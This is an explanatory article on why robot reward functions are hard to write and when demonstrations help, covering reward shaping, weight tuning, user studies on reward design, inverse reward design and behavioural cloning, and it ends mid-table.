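# Why robot rewards are hard to write and when demonstration is easier: driving, knot tying and human-robot cooperation

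## Background: telling a robot what to do by reward or by example

In robot learning, a machine acquires a skill from data or practice instead of following movements that an engineer has written out one by one. Someone still has to convey what the skill is. One way is to write a reward function, a formula that scores each step of the robot's behaviour, and let the robot practise until its total score is high. Another is to perform the task, record it, and train the robot on the recording. Many roboticists find the second way easier, though this depends on the task. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, that it can "sometimes" be easier, more efficient or safer for an expert to demonstrate a behaviour than to program it precisely, encode it in a cost function (a reward function with the sign flipped,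 so that lower is better) or let the robot experiment freely.

### A task in numbers

When a robot arm has to push a block across a table to a target, the state is the situation at one moment, including the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the block. An action is what the robot does next, such as a small movement of the arm. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action from what it observes. Mathematically, it assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Robots rarely observe the whole state, however. Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* (2026) that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. One attempt at the task produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The reward function assigns a number to each step of the trajectory, and the return is the sum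 of those numbers.

*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) lists two sensible reward functions for pushing a block. In the first, the robot gets 1 if the block is within 0.05 units of the target and 0 otherwise. In the second, the reward is d₀ − d, where d is the block's current distance from the target. If d₀ is the starting distance, 0.20, and every attempt ends after three pushes, four invented attempts score as follows.

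| Attempt | Distance after each push | Return, first reward | Return, second reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the target | 0.15, 0.10, 0.04 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.31 |
| Falls just short | 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 | 0 | 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.27 |
| Never touches the block | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets near at once, then stops | 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0 | 0.14 + 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.42 |

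The first reward is sparse, meaning that the robot receives it only at a rare event, in this case success. The second is dense, with some feedback at every step. The sparse reward gives a near miss the same score as an arm that never moved, so the robot learns nothing from the difference between them. The dense reward scores them differently, but it also ranks the fourth attempt, which fails, above the first, which succeeds. If the attempts continued to nine pushes and both blocks stayed where they were, the first would rank higher. The ranking therefore depends on the length of an attempt, which few people would consider part of the goal.

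The sum is often discounted so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. At γ = 0.9, the successful attempt has a return of 0.81 under the sparse reward instead of 1. Roy's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that rewards within roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps still matter, so a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 looks about 100 steps ahead.

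Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search for a policy with a high expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce. The robot makes attempts, in the world or in a simulator, and collects rewards. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely, and the cycle repeats, often a very large number of times. Nobody tells the robot which action was right, so it has to try some actions that look worse than its current best to find out whether they are better, but it can't try only those. Gao and colleagues note that attempts on a physical machine use time, equipment and energy, often require human effort for supervision and resets, and may damage something if they fail.

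### What counts as a demonstration

A demonstration is a record of a person performing the task, and its contents depend on how it was made. In driving, the car can log its sensor readings along with the driver's use of the wheel and pedals, so each situation is paired with an action the car could also take. With a robot arm, a person can move the arm through the task by hand while the robot records the motion with its joint sensors, as *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) describes. The person can also steer the arm remotely with a joystick or tracked hand movements, which is called teleoperation. Video requires the least effort from the demonstrator but the most interpretation afterwards, because a human hand looks and moves differently from a gripper. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports that simple imitation from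 video fails because of these differences.

Demonstrating a task also takes effort. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm three tasks by hand-guiding, joystick and hand gestures. They recorded the robot's pose, gripper state and camera images, then had the robot replay each recording under the same conditions. For picking up a peg and dropping it in a bowl, replays of the joystick recordings succeeded 99 per cent of the time. For wrapping a cable around a fixture, hand-guiding was the best method at 58 per cent, while gestures succeeded 49 per cent of the time. Hand-guided cable demonstrations took about 24 seconds on average, and the other two kinds took more than a minute. Most of the failed replays came from slipped grasps, poor alignment or unfinished wrapping rather than from misunderstanding the goal. Eight people is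 a small sample, and replay is a less demanding test than learning because the robot never had to cope with a new situation. But the result suggests that people who know exactly what they want can still give a poor demonstration when the object is floppy and the controls are awkward.

There are two main ways to learn from such records. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each observed situation. It is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train programs to label photographs, and needs no reward function. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library of robot-learning software, recommends it as a pragmatic alternative to reinforcement learning on real robots for that reason, and because it reduces the risks of exploration. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. An ordinary reinforcement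 learning method can then use that function to train a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, although later methods relax the requirement that the demonstrator be perfect.

Preference comparison requires less from a person than demonstration does. The person judges which of two trajectories is better, and an algorithm fits a reward function to many such judgments. As Roy puts it, judging the quality of a solution is often easier than producing one.

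### Hard to state, or hard to learn from

People who complain that rewards are difficult to write may be complaining about either of two things, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes nobody knows exactly what to score. Suppose you ask a housemate to keep the living room tidy. A book lying face down on the armchair might be clutter, or it might be marking someone's place, and it isn't obvious whether three mugs by the sofa are worse than one on the piano. You could judge each case on sight but would struggle to write a scoring sheet that a stranger could apply without you. A robot that practised against your sheet would run into the cases you forgot to cover.

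In other tasks, the reward takes one line to write but gives a beginner almost no help. A bicycle lock with four number wheels has 10,000 settings, and only one opens it. This reward is called sparse, because the other 9,999 settings all give the same result and a failed try doesn't show whether any wheel is right. If you could feel each wheel catch at the right number, the reward would be dense, and you would need at most forty tries.

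Robot tasks can be far harder to solve by chance than the lock. If a task needs ten choices in a row, with four options each time, and only one sequence works, a robot that acts at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the path to the reward is long and specific, random exploration is unlikely to find it in a reasonable time, and the robot may settle into familiar behaviour that earns nothing. Roboticists still use sparse rewards. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) cites ten recent works on robot reinforcement learning that rely on an outcome reward alone, alongside much research into denser rewards.

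The rarity of a reward is an imperfect guide to how hard the task is. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define reward density as the fraction of possible moves that earn more than the usual baseline, and call a reward sparse when that fraction is far below 1. They built a small map with 101 possible moves, 3 of which reached the goal, and removed up to four of the unrewarded moves. This raised the density from 3 in 101 to as much as 3 in 97, yet a random explorer reached the goal less often. In a second experiment, several simulated players had to get past laser beams to reach an exit, and crossing a beam earned no reward. Rewarding each player's first crossing of a beam made them learn a good policy much faster, and the sooner the reward followed the crossing, the better the policy, even though density was the same at every delay. The difficulty of learning from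 a sparse reward therefore seems to depend more on the unrewarded steps needed for success than on the number of rewards. These were small grid worlds, and a robot arm has many more ways to go wrong, but the point about unrewarded steps applies readily to any job with necessary intermediate steps.

Adding rewards for progress can make a task easier to learn, but the designer must then decide what counts as progress and how much each step should count, which brings back the difficulty of specifying the reward. Roy treats efficient learning and faithfulness to the designer's intention as separate aims that often conflict, and observes that sparse rewards are "often natural to specify but difficult to learn from".

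Demonstrations can help with both difficulties. When the criteria are unclear, a good example reflects the trade-offs without anyone having to spell them out. When success is rare, an example shows the robot a way to succeed, so it does not have to search for one. But Gammelli and colleagues say that reinforcement learning may be more effective if the robot can easily make many attempts, for instance in a good simulator, and that imitation may work poorly if the expert is inconsistent or not very good.

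### Doing a thing well without being able to write down why

A person can be good at a task without being able to say what being good at it consists of. The standard example is driving, from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), an early paper on learning from an expert. Abbeel and Ng list some of what a motorway driver has to balance, including a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, not too many lane changes, and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. A reward function needs a weight for each of these. Although both could drive, neither believed he could write down the weights with any confidence. They add that people teach teenagers to drive by showing them how rather than by reciting a reward function.

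Part of the explanation is that a reward function has to rank every trajectory the robot might produce, including absurd ones that no sane driver has had to compare. A driver handles one situation at a time, and mostly meets situations that competent driving leads to. A person can drive for forty years without deciding how many lane changes a saved minute is worth. Roy makes the related point that designers picture particular scenes when they write a reward and cannot picture all the circumstances that a robot will reach by exploring.

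A goal that is easy to put into words can still be hard to write as a reward. Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that the true reward in driving may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but hard to express as a function of the states. Even when the goal is just to wash a cup, Gao and colleagues observe that a robot can carry out every motion successfully and leave the cup dirty; cleanliness needs its own observable criterion.

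For other tasks, a reward function has an advantage over a demonstration, because whoever writes it only has to recognise a good result. Many people can see that a knot is tied properly but could not tie it themselves. A robot that learns from a reward can also outperform its teacher, which is how a program came to beat the best human players at Go.

### Three cases

In driving, people have not agreed on what to score. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear and the passengers' experience as relevant quantities, and the interested parties range from the manufacturer to the cyclist in the next lane. In knot tying, the goal is a topological state, defined by which parts of the rope cross over or under which others, whatever the rope's exact shape. A computer can easily test for this state,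 but a robot that tries movements at random will almost never reach it. In human-robot cooperation, such as preparing a meal with someone in a small kitchen, the same action can help one partner and annoy another, so a score for the robot's behaviour has to take account of the person it is working with.

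## How hand-written rewards go wrong: terms, weights, shaping and tuning

To write a reward function by hand, a designer usually lists the outcomes that matter, chooses a measurable proxy for each, combines the proxies in a weighted sum, then trains a policy and adjusts whatever looks wrong. A mistake in an early step often goes unnoticed until the trained robot behaves oddly.

### Choosing the terms

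Suppose the job is to drive a passenger across town. Most people would start with objectives like avoiding traffic, avoiding tolls and driving smoothly. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, recommend asking why each of these matters, then asking the same about each answer. Avoiding traffic saves time and avoiding tolls saves money, so the list shrinks to time, cost, collisions and the passenger's discomfort.

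The obvious danger is leaving something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only lawns and dirt paths in mind, so her reward function has no penalty for lava. When the robot later meets lava, it drives straight through it. Testing on lawns and paths could not have exposed the gap, because a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour where there is no lava.

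Each outcome then needs a measurement. Shi and Knox suggest seconds for time, dollars for cost, a satisfaction rating for discomfort, and peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) for collisions. Peak acceleration is an imperfect proxy, a quantity that the designer measures in place of the one that matters. It penalises an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian but barely registers a slow scrape along a row of parked cars. Training tends to produce behaviour that exploits such errors whenever doing so raises the score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat the textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dust to collect more. DeepMind (2020) attributes this kind of behaviour to a faulty specification of the task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

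Most algorithms need a Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step, but Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that no such reward can express certain tasks. Even rewarding a robot for ringing a doorbell exactly once is hard unless the state records whether the robot has already rung the bell.

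Designers can also count the same thing more than once. A reward function might have a bonus for progress along the route, a penalty for every second and a bonus for average speed. All three improve when the car goes faster, so speed affects the total more than you would expect from any one of the weights.

### Seconds against collisions

Designers usually combine the terms in a weighted sum, R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is a measurement and each w is its weight. Because the measurements come in different units, the weights act as exchange rates, and a designer can easily set one without noticing the trade-off it implies.

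Suppose a designer subtracts 1 point per second and 500 per collision. A collision then counts as much as a delay of just over eight minutes. A shortcut with a one-in-ten chance of a collision carries an average penalty of 50 points, so the best policy takes it whenever it saves more than 50 seconds. Few designers would accept that trade if asked directly, but it isn't obvious from the numbers 1 and 500.

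If the collision penalty is too large, the best policy can be to stay parked. Suppose a car loses one point per second and 5 million for a collision, a twenty-minute trip has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, and each attempt ends after an hour. Driving then loses an average of 6,200 points, 1,200 for time and 5,000 for collisions, while staying parked for the whole hour loses 3,600. A designer can also weaken the time penalty by accident. Switching from seconds to minutes without changing the weight reduces it to one-sixtieth of its earlier size.

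### Paying for progress

A reward for final outcomes alone is often sparse, so designers add reward shaping, extra reward that guides learning towards the outcome. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a 1999 paper of that name by Ng, Harada and Russell, shows how shaping can reward the wrong behaviour. A bicycle can stand at any of four spots in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between neighbouring spots gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move between spots towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this for as long as the attempt lasts.

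Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a more complicated bicycle task. They rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. In the passage Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The remedy that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed is to charge for a retreat as much as the robot earns for the matching advance. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

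F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example γ is 1, the four spots have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. The table compares the three rewards for a bicycle that starts at the first spot.

| | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for moving forward | Potential-based shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One move forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
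| Forward and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Forward and back ten times, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

Ten pointless laps raise the return from 106 to 116 under the simple bonus, but lower it by 20 under potential-based shaping, the same amount as under the original reward.

The same cancellation happens in any task. When the robot passes through a state, it gains that state's potential on the way in and loses it on the way out. Over a trajectory of T steps, the shaping rewards therefore add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), which depends only on the first and last states, not the route between them. With γ = 1, the total over a loop is zero because the loop ends where it began.

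With discounting, a robot can receive a positive shaping reward for standing still, but this gives idling no advantage. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, γ is 0.99, and the robot stands still one metre away. It receives 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 at every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 1 over an endless attempt. Every other endless trajectory from the same starting point has the same shaping total, as long as the distances stay bounded.

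### What the theorem covers

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a potential-based F leaves the optimal policies of a task unchanged. The proof, as Klassen presents it, is short. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Q satisfies the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows:

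Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over the possible next states s′ and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the brackets are R + F, so this is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. It also lowers the value of any fixed policy in state s by Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped task is nearly optimal for the original.

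Potential-based shaping also changes the ranking of the block-pushing attempts in the background section. A reward of d₀ − d at every push gave a higher return to an attempt that immediately got the block near the target but stopped short than to one that reached the target. With a reward of 1 for success and shaping with Φ = −d and γ = 1, the successful attempt ranks first with a return of 1.16, compared with 0.14 for the early stop, 0.12 for falling just short and 0 for never touching the block.

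The theorem has conditions that robot training can easily break. Without discounting, it requires every policy to eventually reach an end state after which no more reward is available. A time limit is a problem because the leftover term γᵀΦ(last state) then depends on where the robot is when time runs out. In the block example, this term gives different failures different total rewards, which is harmless because the reward for success is much larger.

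The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential for each state is the return the robot could earn from there by acting optimally, but anyone who knew that would already have solved the task, so in practice the designer guesses. For a grid world in which a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time, Klassen gives the potential as minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. For a version in which the learner must first pick up numbered flags in order, the potential rises with each flag collected. Wiewiora (2003) shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that starts with the potentials as its initial estimates of Q makes the same updates throughout training as one that starts without them and receives the shaping reward. The potential is in effect an initial estimate of how good each state is, which experience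 then corrects.

It is less clear how much potential-based shaping helps on a complicated robot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them, which may matter more than speed to someone with a dozen weights to set.

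The converse half of the theorem is that potential-based functions are the only additions that are safe for every possible task. The course notes *Inverse RL* state that this uniqueness assumes freedom to choose how actions lead from one state to another, so some other bonus may do no harm in a particular task. Shaping of any kind also leaves the original reward as it was, so if Alice's reward function has no penalty for lava, the shaped version has none either.

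### Paying for a good position

Designers often reward a robot for being in a useful state rather than for reaching it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how badly a small reward of this kind can turn out. An agent spends a long time in a common state that gives no reward. From there it can reach an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 per step, and then a final state, which gives a large reward, before returning to the common state.

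If the prize is worth 20 and the average wait in the common state is 50 steps, a full round takes 52 steps and earns 19, or about 0.37 per step. A designer who knows that the intermediate state leads to the prize might reward that state with 1, a twentieth of the prize, instead of −1. Staying in the intermediate state forever would then earn 1 per step, while going round for the prize would earn 21 every 52 steps, or about 0.40 per step. The best policy under the new reward is therefore to stay in the intermediate state, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

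Marklund and colleagues attribute the problem to the agent being able to visit the stepping stone any number of times but unable to visit the prize often. Many robot tasks are similar. For example, a gripper can hover over a cup indefinitely but can put it on the shelf only once. A potential-based bonus would avoid this problem, at least without discounting, because a robot that stays in one state gains no potential.

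### Thirty experts and a thirsty robot

The fourth step is to train, look at the result and adjust the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. (Knox and colleagues found trial-and-error design in every driving publication they surveyed.) To see how well this works, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people trained in the field, most of them doctoral students, an hour each to solve a toy problem called Hungry Thirsty.

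A simulated agent spends 200 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at any step unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the aim exactly, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants still added shaping.

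Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the true aim. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 passed, so 53 per cent of the participants had written a reward function that failed to encode the task. The researchers had already shrunk the grid from 6×6 to 4×4 after watching the first 12 people struggle.

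The most common cause was that participants ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, as 83 per cent of them did. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink for ever, even though the ranking looks reasonable.

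Drinking earns the agent 0.3 per step. In the worst layout of the small grid, the food is nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty. If it arrives in time, it earns 0.3 for each of the nine steps there, 1 for each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 for each of the nine steps back. That averages roughly 0.13 per step, less than half of what it gets by staying at the water.

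Only 30 per cent of participants talked about how rewards add up over time. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", because the agent would stay by the water to accumulate reward. That participant still gave this condition a reward of 0.5 in their final submission, which failed for that reason when food and water were in opposite corners.

Trial and error also ties a reward function to the software used in the trials. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the two agreed at 0.07. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. With one algorithm, a particular reward function gave an average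 of 232,055 steps without hunger out of a million steps of training, and with another it gave 107. (Thirty further trials produced a smaller gap, though still a clear one.)

The participants' own work showed the same pattern. Of 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a harsh test, because participants only had to get one agent working, with an algorithm of their choice. It is still a problem for robotics, because a team that upgrades its learning algorithm may have to tune its rewards again. Booth and colleagues suggest defining two separate rewards, one to state the problem and judge the results, and another to serve as a setting of the learning algorithm.

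These results all come from one toy domain, where people had four numbers to choose and everyone knew the true aim. People would probably do worse with more terms and a vaguer aim.

### Eight weights for a lunar lander

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tried a harder case in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a study from Sony AI. Their task was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft should land on a pad between two flags. Its reward function has eight terms. Four measure step-to-step changes in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and the number of legs on the ground. The other four register use of the side engines, use of the main engine, a crash and a safe landing. The default weights differ widely in scale, so giving every term the same weight doesn't work.

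Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees set the eight weights from scratch, trying to match the preferences of an expert who had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. Every practitioner saw 15 of the pairs and, after each change of weights, the returns for both clips under the new weights. Six of the eleven also saw a single score for how well the weights agreed with the expert.

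That score is the trajectory alignment coefficient. For each pair, it checks whether the reward function gives the higher return to the trajectory that the expert preferred. If P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree, the coefficient without ties is (P − Q)/(P + Q). A reward function that agrees on 12 pairs out of 15 scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Complete agreement scores 1 and complete disagreement −1. To allow for ties, the full formula divides by

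√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties and Y those that only the expert ties.

Muslimani and colleagues then trained landers on each participant's final weights. The average rate of landing on the pad was 0.63 with the alignment score and 0.20 without it. Participants who had the score also reported a 30 per cent lower mental workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The group without the score had five people, and its mean of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 is possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person's weights had worked as reliably, the group's average would have doubled.

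The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but the task is clearly difficult. Even when they could see the returns, four out of five qualified people ended up with weights that didn't land the craft on the pad, although the default weights land it every time. Participants changed the weights an average of 50 times without the score and 44 times with it.

The coefficient covers only trajectories that have already been collected, whereas training searches for new ones. A reward function can therefore agree with the expert on every pair and still give a very high return to a bizarre manoeuvre that isn't in any of the clips.

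### Letting the computer set the weights

Since the coefficient is a number to maximise, Muslimani and colleagues went on to let a computer maximise it. A count of agreements is a poor target for that, because it jumps when a pair flips and stays flat in between, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Their Soft-TAC replaces each agreement or disagreement with the smooth quantity

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

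where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the expert preferred trajectory 1 and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the curve rises. The average over all pairs approaches the original coefficient as α grows.

The usual method, cross-entropy, penalises a mistaken ranking more the larger the mistake, so a few mislabelled pairs can change the weights a lot. Under Soft-TAC the penalty levels off, so badly misfitting pairs lose their influence. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large α, wrong labels don't change which reward function is best, provided that every pair has a less than one-half chance of being mislabelled and that some available reward function fits all the correct labels.

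In Lunar Lander, agents trained with the weights Soft-TAC learned landed on the pad 70% of the time, against 50% for cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance. They did significantly better than agents trained with weights people had set without the alignment score. The gain was clearer in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Given 1,429 pairs of laps, with the faster lap in each pair labelled as better, Soft-TAC raised the weight on progress from the default of 1.0 to 7.0, while cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5. Laps averaged 271 seconds with Soft-TAC, 276 with the default reward and 278 with cross-entropy. From other comparisons, Soft-TAC learned an aggressive style with almost no penalty for collisions and a timid one with no reward for overtaking.

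In the racing experiments, people wrote the reward terms and fixed most of the weights, and the computer set only one or two weights at a time. For a simulated hopping robot, the method had to learn an entire reward function without ready-made terms. The resulting policy earned about 1,011 points on the task's true reward, compared with 2,540 for a policy trained directly on that reward.

### Asking for the terms and weights in order

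Shi and Knox's structured workflow, published in August 2026, covers the first three of the designer's steps. After asking the "why" questions and choosing measurements, the designer draws a diagram of which measurements cause which. A measurement needs no separate term if the reward function already covers all of its direct causes. For example, if hard braking is the only listed cause of both discomfort and brake wear, one term for hard braking covers both. An algorithm then finds the least demanding set of terms that covers every measurement, which removes much of the double counting.

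Replacing an outcome with its cause in a reward has a drawback, though. Shi and Knox themselves warn that shaping terms tend to encode people's beliefs about how to do a task instead of what they want from it. A penalty on hard braking seems to have the same problem, because it also discourages emergency stops.

The designer finds the weights by asking "would you rather" questions about imaginary trips. Suppose a minute of the passenger's time is worth between nothing and a dollar. The designer asks whether the passenger would pay 50 cents to arrive a minute sooner. If the answer is yes, the designer next asks about 75 cents, and if it is no, about 25 cents. Seven answers narrow the range to less than a cent. With more terms, each answer rules out part of a many-dimensional region of possible weights, and the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of terms.

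The method assumes that a weighted sum can express what the person wants, that every outcome has some measurable stand-in, that somebody knows the causal diagram, and that the person answers consistently. The last assumption may be the most fragile, since one careless answer permanently discards the correct weights. Shi and Knox present only process and theory. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) provide some experimental support for the imaginary comparisons in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*. They learned better-aligned rewards from these comparisons than they got by asking a language model to write the reward directly.

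### Treating the written reward as a clue

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the expectation that the designer will get the reward wrong. In inverse reward design, the robot takes the written reward function as evidence about the true one and considers where the designer tested it. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind:

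P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in those environments).

A higher β represents a more reliable designer. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula then gives a probability for each candidate true reward, given the written one.

Alice was equally likely to write the reward she did whether her true reward penalised lava heavily or not at all, because she tested it where there was no lava. The robot is therefore uncertain about lava but fairly sure about grass. If it plans cautiously, preferring routes that are acceptable under all the likely true rewards, it drives round the lava. In grid-world tests, this approach worked substantially better than taking the written reward literally, including when the robot had no sensor category for lava and had to notice that the raw readings were unfamiliar.

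An exact calculation is usually impractical because it would require solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer might have written. One shortcut is to work out what the written reward makes the robot do in the test environments, treat that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and run inverse reinforcement learning on them.

To infer the true reward, the robot has to know which environments the designer had in mind, and the true reward has to be among the candidates it considers. The inference also assumes that Alice's reward produces good behavior on grass and dirt, so its premise is false if the reward fails even there. A cautious robot that avoids whatever its designer never tested will also avoid harmless new things, such as a doormat.

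### One environment at a time

Much of the work of tuning comes from changes that fix the robot's behaviour in one situation and break it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment without considering the others. A program then treats each function as evidence about a single true reward, using the same kind of formula as inverse reward design, and multiplies the probabilities together.

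They tested this on grid worlds, where 30 people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for five environments, and on a robot arm that had to move around a person and some fragile objects. Designing a separate reward for each environment took 51 per cent less time on average than designing one reward for all of them at once. In new environments, the gap between the true reward earned by the resulting plans and the best possible true reward was 70 per cent smaller. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and the two methods performed about equally when every environment contained all of them.

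The method assumes that the designer succeeds in each environment separately, and that the errors in one are independent of those in the others. A designer who never thinks of wet roads will leave them out of every reward function, and combining the functions can't add them. In the grid-world study, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the correct path in each environment and asked for a reward function that would produce it, so the participants didn't have to decide what they wanted and were already working from a demonstration.

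## How robots learn from demonstrations, and what they must still be told

Behavioural cloning is simpler and more common than inverse reinforcement learning, but a robot that copies a person's actions soon gets into situations the person never reached.

### Copying the actions

Suppose someone plays a racing game while a computer records the screen and the joystick five times a second. A lap of 200 seconds gives 1,000 pairs, each with an observation o and an action a. Behavioural cloning looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write this as

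maximise Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ),

where the sum is over all the recorded pairs. A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 loses 0.11 on that pair, while one that gives it 0.01 loses 4.6. If the policy predicts a steering angle with a fixed random spread, maximising the sum is the same as minimising the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles.

All the training observations come from the person's driving, but once the policy is in control, its own actions affect its next observations. If it steers slightly too far, the car ends up closer to the edge than the person ever drove. The training data doesn't include that view, so the next action is likely to be worse. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use "covariate shift" and the resulting build-up of mistakes "compounding error".

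In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to copy a human driver in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The program kept falling off, and more laps of human driving didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the program trained to copy it had no example of how to get unstuck. It often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there.

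### Why mistakes can grow with the square of the length

Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits. If J is the expected total cost, a theorem by Ross and Bagnell gives

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

The clone could make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of at most ε at each. After that it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the task, up to T in total. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × ε × T = T²ε.

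The table uses ε = 0.001, or one mistake in a thousand decisions, at five decisions a second. It compares a task in which each mistake spoils only one step with a task in which the first mistake spoils every later step.

| Length of task | Bad steps if each mistake spoils one step | Bad steps if the first mistake spoils the rest | Bound, T²ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds (T = 100) | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
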